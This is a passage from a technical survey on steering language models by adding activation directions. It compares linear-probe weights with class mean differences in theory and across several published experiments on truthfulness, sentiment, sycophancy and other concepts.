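Weights also vary more than mean differences when the training examples change. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median cosine between these was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, compared with 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference. Any two of the five training sets shared three-quarters of their questions, so weights from entirely separate questions would probably agree less. Each version also had its own cross-validated penalty, which may explain some of the variation in the weights.

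The mean difference is stable because it requires only two averages and no matrix inverse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how many examples a stable estimate takes, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For most of them, the mean difference from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the one from all 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so the agreement is somewhat higher than it would be with fresh data.

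Brain-imaging researchers often reduce the remaining variation by averaging. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* predicts behaviour from a 400 by 400 table of brain connections. It computes the covariance of each connection with the predicted score in every training set, then averages these covariances over 40 splits of the data. Averaging the raw weights would also make them steadier, but it would not remove the weights that cancel noise.

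A direction can be stable across samples and still depend on how the researcher elicited the concept. In the same 36 sets of questions, mean differences for the same behaviour had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.86 between different prompt formats, for example with or without an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer gave very stable vectors, and 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most sets, but the direction was far from the one that other formats gave.

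## Which direction should steer better, in theory?

Theory favours the probe's weights under some assumptions and the mean difference under others. The filter–pattern result can't determine which steers better, because it only describes how activations vary with the concept in the data, while the effect of steering depends on the model's later layers. The choice also depends on whether the goal is to make the smallest change to the activation or to keep it as close as possible to those the model normally produces.

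### The first-order account of steering

Let f(x) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-odds of a positive word over a negative one. For a small push v,

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + g·v

where g is the downstream gradient. Each entry of g is the rate at which f rises with one coordinate, and a single backward pass through the model computes all of them. Among pushes of equal length, the one along g has the largest effect. Any other push has that effect multiplied by the cosine of its angle with g.

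If the later layers read the concept exactly as the probe does, g points along w, and a push along the probe's weights has the largest effect per unit length. A push of the same length along the mean difference then has a fraction cos(w, δ) of that effect, which is 0.45 in the two-channel Gaussian example. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a push along the probe's weights as the minimum-energy path, so a failure of that push is strong evidence that a direction good for reading need not be good for writing. In some of the cases it tested, the push had no effect at any strength, which suggests that g was nearly at right angles to w.

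The gradient approximation is accurate for small steps. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steered four language models along directions from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of thousands of features. For small steps, the median ratio of the measured effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001. For steps five times a feature's largest normal activation, the prediction was badly off for most directions.

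A cruder estimate of g skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output layer to the steering vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well the output layer could read each of 24 two-valued concepts from an intermediate activation. This readability correlated with the strength of the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87. At some earlier layers, the concepts were present but the output layer could not read them, and steering had no effect.

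### What should a push cost?

Park and colleagues treat steering as the cheapest move that reaches a given probe score, so the best direction depends on the definition of cost. If the cost is length, the answer is w. But a short push can still take an activation far from anything the model produces on ordinary text. An alternative cost is the noise distance,

√(vᵀΣ_W⁻¹v)

which is the length of v after whitening, in standard deviations of the within-class noise. To maximise g·v at a fixed noise distance, we set the gradient of g·v equal to a multiple of the gradient of vᵀΣ_W⁻¹v. This makes g proportional to Σ_W⁻¹v, so

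v ∝ Σ_W g

If the model's readout g is the discriminant Σ_W⁻¹δ, the best push is the mean difference δ. This argument for the mean difference therefore assumes that the model's readout of the concept matches the probe's. It differs from the argument for w only in the penalty on the push. If the penalty uses the total covariance instead, the best push is Σg, which is Haufe and colleagues' formula applied to the model's readout.

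In the two-channel example, the probe score x₁ + 2x₂ differs by 3 between the class averages. Two pushes can raise it by that amount:

| | Along w | Along δ |
|---|---|---|
| Push | (0.6, 1.2) | (3, 0) |
| Rise in probe score | 3 | 3 |
| Change in x₁ | 0.6 | 3 |
| Length | 1.34 | 3 |
| Noise distance | 5.57 | 4.63 |

The push along w is less than half as long as the push along δ, but most of it goes into x₂, which it changes by 1.2, or about three within-class standard deviations. From the average of the negative class, (−1.5, 0), the push along δ lands exactly on the positive average, (1.5, 0). The push along w lands on (−0.9, 1.2), which is 3.1 noise units from the positive average, and fewer than 1 per cent of positive examples lie that far out. Changing the strength of the push along w doesn't help much, because the activation never comes closer than 2.6 noise units to the positive average.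 *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) limits the strength of each push using this kind of distance to the target class, and a tight enough limit would rule out any push along w.

In this example, a push along δ has a noise distance only 17 per cent smaller than that of a push along w with the same effect on the score. The difference can be much larger in real activations. If the noise variance along some axes is 10,000 times that along others, the push along w can have up to 50 times the noise distance of the push along δ.

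The noise distance also treats the data as an ellipsoid around each average, but real activations can lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line from one day's average to another's, it cut across the inside of the loop, and the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. When they moved it along the loop, the probability shifted through the days in order. So steering by a mean difference can end among real activations and still pass through a region without any. Even in the two-channel example, the halfway point is 2.3 noise units from both averages.

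A different cost is the change in the model's predictions as a whole. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give the general rule that a cost of the form vᵀMv makes M⁻¹g the best push. With M equal to the identity matrix, this is g, and with M = Σ_W⁻¹ it is Σ_W g. Their own choice is

M = JᵀHJ

where J describes how the final activation responds to x, and H is the probability-weighted vocabulary covariance that dual steering uses. To second order, ½vᵀMv is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the push. In tests on verb forms in three models, the mean difference disturbed unrelated predictions 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as this method in the median case. Pushing along g itself disturbed them 1.3 to 2.5 times as much, so neither simple direction was consistently better by this measure.

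Wurgaft and colleagues argue that staying near the data and keeping the predictions natural are nearly the same goal. In tasks about weekdays, months, letters and ages, distances along their curves of average activations correlated at 0.89 to 0.999 with distances along the matching curves of output distributions. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.89. This supports a data-based penalty, but the curves run through averages for different answers, so they don't show that noise within a class is the right basis for that penalty when a concept has two values.

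Some other arguments for the mean difference apply only where it points the same way as the probe. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that δ is the shortest route across the boundary between two classes if they separate along a principal axis of the data. Multiplying such a δ by the inverse covariance changes only its length, so w has the same direction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) assumes Gaussian classes with identity covariance and derives δ as the direction in which an activation becomes more typical of the positive class relative to the negative one. If the classes share any other covariance, the same calculation gives the discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹δ.

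### Belrose's worst-case theorem

The arguments so far require knowledge of g. In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose (2023) asked which push is safest when the model's readout is unknown. Suppose the model scores the concept with a linear predictor

η(x) = β·x + α

and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the researcher's labels. The loss must be convex. Raising the score must never increase the loss for a positive example or reduce it for a negative one. The usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines qualify.

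A linear predictor is **admissible** if its average loss is strictly lower than that of the best constant guess. Belrose assumes only that the model's readout is admissible for the labels, so the labels can contain errors or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses.

Every admissible predictor has β·δ > 0. To prove this, suppose β·δ ≤ 0. Then the average score of the positive examples is no higher than that of the negative examples.

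1. Replace each example's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss cannot rise.
2. Replace both class averages with the overall average. Positive examples' scores rise or stay the same, and negative examples' scores fall or stay the same, so again the loss cannot rise.
3. Every example now has the same score, so the loss is at least that of the best constant guess. The original loss was at least as high, and the predictor was therefore not admissible.

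Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β·δ > 0 gives an admissible predictor after a suitable positive rescaling and choice of α. The possible readouts therefore fill the half-space on δ's side, and δ is the only steering direction that raises all their scores.

A push along a direction other than δ can move a readout's score the wrong way. In the two-channel example, the readout x₁ − x₂ is wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is poor, but it can still be admissible. The push along w, (0.6, 1.2), lowers its score by 0.6, whereas the push along δ raises it by 3.

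The post states the result as a maximin problem, in which the best unit-length push u is the one whose smallest gain u·β over all admissible predictors is largest. The solution is u = δ/|δ|.

The theorem guarantees that steering along δ gives a positive gain, but the gain can be as small as we like. An admissible predictor stays admissible if we shrink β towards zero and choose a suitable constant, because scores that vary even slightly in the right direction beat a constant guess. The gain can still be tiny if we fix the length of β, because β can be almost at right angles to δ. Any other steering direction gives a negative gain for some admissible readout. To guarantee a minimum gain along δ, we would have to assume a minimum gap β·δ between the average scores of the two classes.

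*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless presents the theorem as proof that the mean difference is the optimal intervention when the model's parameters are unknown. The mean difference is optimal only against the worst possible readout, and training is unlikely to produce a readout like x₁ − x₂, which adds noise instead of cancelling it. Belrose notes in his post that the best push is along β when β is known. The guarantee also covers any readout that predicts the labels, including one for a different attribute that is correlated with them.

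### How do the later layers read the concept?

One hypothesis is that later layers cancel noise as a probe does. Another is that they respond to the raw pattern, so that g points along δ. In the two-channel example, these correspond to g = (1, 2) and g = (1, 0), and they make different predictions:

| | Layers cancel noise | Layers read the raw pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream gradient g | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
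| Best push per unit length | w | δ |
| Best push per noise unit | δ | Σ_W δ |
| Effect of the push (0.6, 1.2) along w | 3 | 0.6 |
| Effect of the push (3, 0) along δ | 3 | 3 |

The mean difference is the best push in two of the four combinations of hypothesis and measure of push size, and w is the best in one. In the fourth, the best push is Σ_W δ, which is proportional to (1, −0.29). It raises x₁ and slightly lowers x₂ because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated.

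Steering along δ cannot distinguish the hypotheses, since both predict an effect of 3. *ObserverBench* (2026) states more generally that two linear readouts predict the same effect for a fixed push when the difference between their weights is perpendicular to the push. Here the difference is (0, 2) and the push is (3, 0). An experiment that distinguishes the hypotheses needs a push that also changes x₂, such as one along w.

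There is a good reason to expect noise cancellation. A model that responded to x₁ alone would make several times as many errors as the discriminant, and training should favour the more accurate readout. Guo and colleagues use a classical result that makes this more precise. If the activations are Gaussian, the average gradient is

ḡ = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, f)

If the behaviour f also varies with the activations only through the label, Cov(x, f) points along δ, and ḡ points along the discriminant. But real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and a model's behaviour rarely depends on them through just one label. A probe trained on 1,000 reviews also learns to cancel the noise in those reviews, while the model learned from far more varied text, where the noise may differ. The model's layers could cancel noise using different weights from the probe's.

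Sadeghi and Becker found evidence favouring the raw pattern. They assumed that only the part of a push that lies along δ changes behaviour. From this, they predicted the steering effect, at equal side effects, of 14 directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across three models and two concepts.

The correlations overstate the fit, because two smooth curves can correlate highly even when their values differ. For truthfulness in Gemma, the best probe had 0.64 times the effect of δ, compared with a prediction of 0.33. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, some directions between the probe and δ also steered better than predicted, with 1.29 and 1.51 times the effect of δ, compared with predictions of 1.12 and 1.19. In those cases, g must have a component at right angles to δ.

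The same data are much harder to explain if the model reads the concept exactly as the probe does. The probe directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along δ. If g had pointed along the probe, these pushes should have had roughly 3 to 6 times the effect of δ, but the best probes had at most about the same effect.

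Other evidence is less favourable to a simple rule. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The direction that best separated the activations steered weakly and caused repetition, but the average of four logistic-regression probes steered well. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot. It carried a probe's weights back through the action head, the part of the model that produces movements, and the resulting direction steered the robot's behaviour. This method uses the model's later computation, so it comes closer to calculating g than a probe fitted directly to x does.

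The later layers may also barely respond to some of the directions that a probe uses. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models, with f as the total probability of words that express the concept. They write the first-order effect g·v as a product of three factors:

- **Capacity** is how much the push changes the model's output scores for words in general.
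- **Responsiveness** is how easily the probability of the concept's words can change in this context. It is low when they are almost impossible or almost certain.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the output scores and membership in the set of concept words. A negative value means that the push suppresses the concept.

At equal length, mean differences had 26 per cent more capacity than probe weights, and probe weights had 38 per cent more than random directions. The models' sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. When Shafran and Geva restricted each probe to the 128 most sensitive directions, steering scores improved by 17 to 118 per cent in the median, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Some of the probes' weights therefore helped detection a little but had almost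 no effect in the later layers.

The best direction also changed with the context. For the same concept, the locally best directions in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction computed in one context had at most 40 per cent of the best possible alignment in another. Any fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, whether it comes from probe weights or a mean difference.

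### Why a probe's prediction can miss the effect of a push

Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap between what a linear regression predicts and what an intervention does to first order. They regress the behaviour f on a score computed from the activation, and use the slope to predict the effect of a push:

predicted change − actual first-order change = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

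The **Stein residual** arises because a slope fitted across examples can differ from the model's average local slope. Suppose f(x) = x³ and the data contain only x = −1 and x = 1. The fitted line has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. The residual is zero if f is linear, or if the activations are Gaussian with an invertible covariance.

The **omitted-variable term** contains the filter–pattern distinction. When the score x₁ + 2x₂ rises by 3 in the two-channel data, the activation changes by (3, 0) on average. A push along w changes it by (0.6, 1.2) instead. The term is the difference between these displacements multiplied by the average gradient:

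(2.4, −1.2)·ḡ

If the later layers respond only to x₁, then ḡ = (1, 0) and the term is 2.4. The regression predicts a change of 3, but the push produces only 0.6. If ḡ = (1, 2), the term is zero and the prediction is correct.

The **edit–gradient covariance** matters when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across examples. This can happen when researchers delete a feature that is strong in some texts and absent from others. Steering adds the same vector every time, so the covariance is zero.

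In the four models that Guo and colleagues tested, the effect of steering along a feature was typically only 3 to 5 per cent of the regression slope. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each at least about half as large as the slope. When they deleted single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the regression.

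These gaps are probably larger than they would be for an ordinary concept probe. Each regression used the score of one feature at the final token, so everything else that varied with that score contributed to the omitted-variable term. A regression of the behaviour on all the coordinates has no such term if the covariance matrix is invertible. A concept probe, however, predicts a label instead of the behaviour, and the formula does not measure the error from that substitution.

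Guo and colleagues also prove that two models can behave identically on every observed activation and still respond differently to a push in a direction in which those activations never vary. Without further assumptions about the later layers, neither a mean difference nor a set of probe weights can determine the effect of such a push. Anyone with access to the model can instead compute the model's gradient or run the intervention.

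## Which direction steers language models better in experiments?

In most published comparisons, adding the mean difference δ to a model's activations changes its behaviour more than adding a probe's weights w does. The advantage ranges from almost nothing to more than tenfold, depending on the model, the concept, and how researchers set the distance to push along each direction. For some concepts, a direction between the two steers better than either.

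### The first comparisons

The expectation that the mean difference steers better goes back to the 2023 experiments of Li and colleagues on truthfulness. They steered individual attention heads of LLaMA-7B instead of the residual stream. They trained a probe on the output of every head to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones, and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote an answer, they added this vector to the output of each chosen head at every token:

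α σ u

Here u is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along u, and α sets the strength. The score for answers that are both true and informative rises and then falls as α increases, because strong steering makes the model decline to comment more often. Li and colleagues therefore searched for the best α separately for each direction.

| Direction | Best α | True and informative | Change in unrelated predictions (KL) |
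|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, on ordinary web text. Steering along the mean difference gained 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights, but it caused 4.5 times as much divergence. For small pushes, divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a factor of 4.5 corresponds to a push about twice as strong. If the gain grew in proportion to the push, the mean difference would have gained only about 5.6 points with the same divergence as the probe weights, so its advantage at equal divergence may have been small. Pushing harder along the probe weights would not have matched the 11.8 points, since 15 was already their best strength.

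Marks and Tegmark ran a cleaner test on LLaMA-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They computed directions from one kind of statement, such as claims about cities, and tested them on another, claims about the meaning of Spanish words. The prompt contained two statements with the labels TRUE or FALSE and then a third statement without one. They pushed the residual stream at the end of the third statement and measured PD, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

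NIE = (PD with the push − PD without it) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

A value of 0 means the push had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Each cell in the table gives the effect of making false statements look true, followed by the effect of making true statements look false.

| Training statements | 13B, probe | 13B, mean difference | 70B, probe | 70B, mean difference |
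|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

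In the 13B model, the mean difference had about 2 to 14 times the effect of the logistic-regression weights. In the 70B model, the two effects were much closer, and the weights had the larger effect in three of the ten comparisons. In all three, the aim was to make the model treat true statements as false.

The last row is odd because its training texts contain no facts. Each text ends in either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained on these texts are poor at classifying truth in general, yet adding the mean difference still made the 13B model label false statements as true. For the Spanish words, truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so adding it may have worked by making a statement look probable. Marks and Tegmark leave the result unexplained. A strong steering effect does not prove that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

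### How far to push along each direction

Steering experiments must choose how much of a direction to add, so comparing directions requires a rule for setting the length of each added vector. Marks and Tegmark chose each length so that adding the vector to the average false statement would raise its probe score to that of the average true statement. For the mean difference δ, the added vector is δ itself. For a probe with weights w, it is the projection of δ onto w, which has length |δ| cos(w, δ). This rule therefore always gives the probe weights a shorter vector than the mean difference.

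The two-channel Gaussian example, with w along (1, 2) and δ = (3, 0), shows how much such rules matter. The last three columns give the effect of pushing along w divided by the effect of pushing along δ, for three possible downstream gradients g.

| Rule | Push along w | Push along δ | g = (1, 0) | g = (1, 0.5) | g = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | (1.34, 2.68) | (3, 0) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
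| One standard deviation | (0.33, 0.65) | (1.81, 0) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| One class gap | (0.6, 1.2) | (3, 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Equal side effect | (1.88, 3.76) | (3, 0) | 0.63 | 1.25 | 3.13 |

Side effects depend on the rest of the model, which the example doesn't specify. So the last row assumes that the push along w must be 1.4 times as long as the one along δ to disturb unrelated text equally, a typical ratio in Sadeghi and Becker's measurements.

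With g = (1, 0.5), the probe weights are 25 per cent better than the mean difference at equal side effect and 60 per cent worse at one class gap, although the model and the directions are the same in both comparisons. The standard-deviation rule of Li and colleagues puts the probe weights at as great a disadvantage as the class-gap rule does, because a good probe points in a direction along which the activations vary little. Their search over α partly offset this disadvantage.

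If the later layers respond only to the part of a push that lies along δ, then at equal length the probe weights have an effect equal to δ's effect times the cosine of the angle between them. When both pushes are scaled to one class gap, the cosine is squared. With that scaling, a cosine of 0.41 is enough to produce the difference between 0.13 and 0.77 in the first row of Marks and Tegmark's results. At equal length, the effects of the same two directions would differ by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 6.

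The class-gap rule is still a good test of whether the model reads the concept exactly as the probe does. If it does, g points along w and the two pushes have equal effects, as in the last column of the table. The effects in the 13B results are far from equal, which is strong evidence that this model doesn't use the logistic-regression readout. But someone who wants to change a model's behaviour with as little damage as possible needs to compare the pushes at equal side effect.

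### More behaviours and concepts

Two comparisons from 2025 cover many more concepts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) tested seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, including refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and wealth seeking. Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. When steered with the mean difference, the model gave that answer an average probability of 62 to 88 per cent, depending on the behaviour, compared with 40 to 79 per cent when steered with the weights of a linear classifier. The mean difference produced the higher probability for all seven behaviours, by 6 to 27 percentage points.

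Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector in a certain sense. Among all fixed vectors v, it minimises the average of

|h₊ − h₋ − v|²

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two answers to the same question. This is the familiar fact that an average minimises the squared distance to a set of points. It holds for any model, whatever the later layers do with the activation, so it can't predict which vector changes behaviour more.

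The experiment also limited the length of the classifier's vector, because Im and Li scaled its weights to one standard deviation and allowed multiples of only up to 3. In their two-dimensional illustration, the resulting vector points in nearly the right direction but is much too short, so a larger multiple might have narrowed the gap on some behaviours. They also note that when a classifier's weights start at zero, the first training step moves them almost exactly along the mean difference, and later steps can turn them away from it. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a heavy penalty on the weights.

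*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept has only 144 training examples, half of which contain it. Wu and colleagues scaled the directions to unit length and tried a range of strengths on instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction on half of the instructions and scored the other half, so the benchmark compares directions at their best trade-offs between effect and damage. This is closer to practical use than one class gap, though the result depends on how the language model rates slightly garbled sentences.

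The mean difference was among the best detectors in this benchmark. Sadeghi and Becker summarise its comparison with the trained probe by saying that two directions can detect a concept equally well and still steer differently. When detection is equal, a difference in steering can't be explained by one method having found the concept and the other having missed it. Wu and colleagues also trained a single vector for detection and steering, and it did well at both, so the two goals don't always require separate vectors. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any vector.

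### A reversal for sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio compared the directions on deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered five neighbouring layers at once, in steps measured in class gaps. For the main measure, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered YES or NO when asked whether the behaviour was present. Steering that makes the model answer YES has changed its judgement of the transcript.

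They steered the model with three directions: the mean difference, ordinary logistic-regression weights, and the weights of a logistic probe that learns which tokens to attend to. On real conversations unlike the training texts, a push of two class gaps towards "high stakes" had an effect of 1.34 with the mean difference, 0.68 with the attention probe's weights and 0.32 with the ordinary weights. The ranking was the same for deception, but the effect sizes depended heavily on the texts. On statements like those in training, the effect reached 1.53 with the mean difference and 0.13 with the ordinary weights. On one of the two sets of unfamiliar texts, no effect was larger than 0.09, and the ordinary weights pushed the model the wrong way.

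For sycophancy, the probe with learned attention steered best, with an effect of 0.77 on unfamiliar texts. The ordinary logistic-regression weights still came last and had almost no effect, so the reversal does not show that probe weights steer better in general. Bajwa and Poesio attribute it partly to the training replies, which all followed one template and differed mostly in the final word. The mean difference and the ordinary weights were both computed from averages over the whole reply, which mix that word with many uninformative ones, while the attention probe could focus on the final word. A mean difference taken at the last token was the best sycophancy detector on both test sets, but they never steered with it. Without that test, the steering result is better evidence about where to read the activations than about how w and δ compare.

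Bajwa and Poesio also had the steered model write replies, 24 for each setting, and had another language model rate them from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. The ratings barely changed in most cases. On the unfamiliar deception texts, they stayed within 1.4 points of the unsteered model's ratings, and on the unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, steering with the mean difference raised them only from 1.67 to 2.38. Steering that changes the model's judgement of a transcript may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

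There were two exceptions. On high-stakes texts like those in training, the mean difference raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5, while both logistic directions reached about 5.3. For sycophancy, a push of one class gap along the mean difference raised the rating from about 1 to more than 9, the strongest effect of any direction at this setting. But coherence fell sharply, and the same push made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, which was the worst result on the YES-or-NO measure.

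Two features of the design favour the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio chose the five layers where the mean difference had the largest effect on the YES-or-NO measure, then tested the other directions there. They also used the class-gap rule, which gives probe weights shorter pushes. These choices make the sizes of the performance gaps between directions hard to trust, but they can't explain why the ordinary weights sometimes pushed the wrong way.

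### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions spanning the family w_λ, which runs from noise-correcting probes at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. They compared the directions at equal side effect in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

For truthfulness, the effect is how much steering raises the log-likelihood of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt is the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones. The side effect is the divergence between the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without steering.

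To compare directions at equal side effects, Sadeghi and Becker first pushed the activation along δ by a tenth of its length (a hundredth in Gemma) and recorded the side effect. For each of the other directions, they tried six strengths and interpolated between the two whose side effects lay on either side of δ's.

Detection worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and steering worked best with directions closer to δ. The table gives the range of λ in which detection and steering were each within one standard error of their best values. It also gives the steering effect at λ = τ divided by the effect of δ. The last column compares δ with the best steering direction, which was chosen on half of the held-out data and tested on the other half.

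| Concept and model | Best detection | Best steering | Effect at λ = τ | Best direction, relative to δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

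For truthfulness, the best probes were weak steering vectors, and no direction clearly steered better than δ. In Qwen, the gain over δ was 9.6 per cent, just below the 10 per cent threshold that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as δ, and directions between the probes and δ steered 27 to 56 per cent better.

The gain for sentiment depends on which texts the directions are computed from. In these runs, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the model was steered on the shorter prompt with the set phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with directions computed from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen, and the direction at λ = τ had only 0.22 to 0.54 times the effect of δ. A plausible reason is that a mean difference from long reviews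 includes differences that are irrelevant after the set phrase, and correcting for noise happens to remove some of them. A δ computed from the steering prompts would contain fewer of these differences to remove.

Matching the texts for truthfulness meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. This changed the results little in LLaMA and Qwen. In Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now had 1.30 times the effect of δ, and the best direction had 1.87 times. Most of that advantage arose because δ's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The best steering direction was still closer to δ than the best detector was, but in Gemma a good detector now steered better than the mean difference.

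The split between the two tasks held across these variations. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to δ than the best detectors did. The ranges overlapped in only four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where δ did not steer at all. The 60 combinations cover only three models and two concepts, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would. The split also held when the push rotated the activation towards a direction instead of adding to it, in the four cases where a rotation could reach the same side effect.

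These results are for gentle pushes, with budgets between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. Li and colleagues' best mean-difference push caused a divergence of 0.27, roughly a hundred times the largest of these budgets. Sadeghi and Becker checked budgets from a quarter to four times their own, and the best steering direction always had λ of at least 3τ. The ranking may not hold for pushes strong enough to change most answers, because the gradient approximation breaks down for large steps.

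A third concept gives some evidence about real answers. Sadeghi and Becker asked 4,000 trivia questions, allowed the reply "I don't know", and computed directions for questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. They then steered towards "unknown" and measured how many of the wrong answers that the model had given inconsistently became abstentions. At equal side effect, the mean difference raised this share by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18, and a random direction by 7, 9 and 1. So a probe direction can be nearly as good as the mean difference at changing actual answers.

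### Predicting the effect from the angle

Sadeghi and Becker's assumption that only the part of a push along δ changes behaviour gives a formula for every direction in the family:

effect of w_λ / effect of δ ≈ (a_λ / a_δ) × cos(w_λ, δ)

where a_λ and a_δ are the lengths of the pushes that use up the budget. The cosine alone is the prediction at equal length. At equal side effect, the prediction needs the measured side effects as well as the angles, but no steering result except that of δ.

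| Predicted / measured effect relative to δ | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
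| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the prediction is nearly exact from 10τ upwards but slightly overestimates the probe's performance at τ. For sentiment in the same two models, the prediction is too low everywhere, because in this case g also has a component orthogonal to δ.

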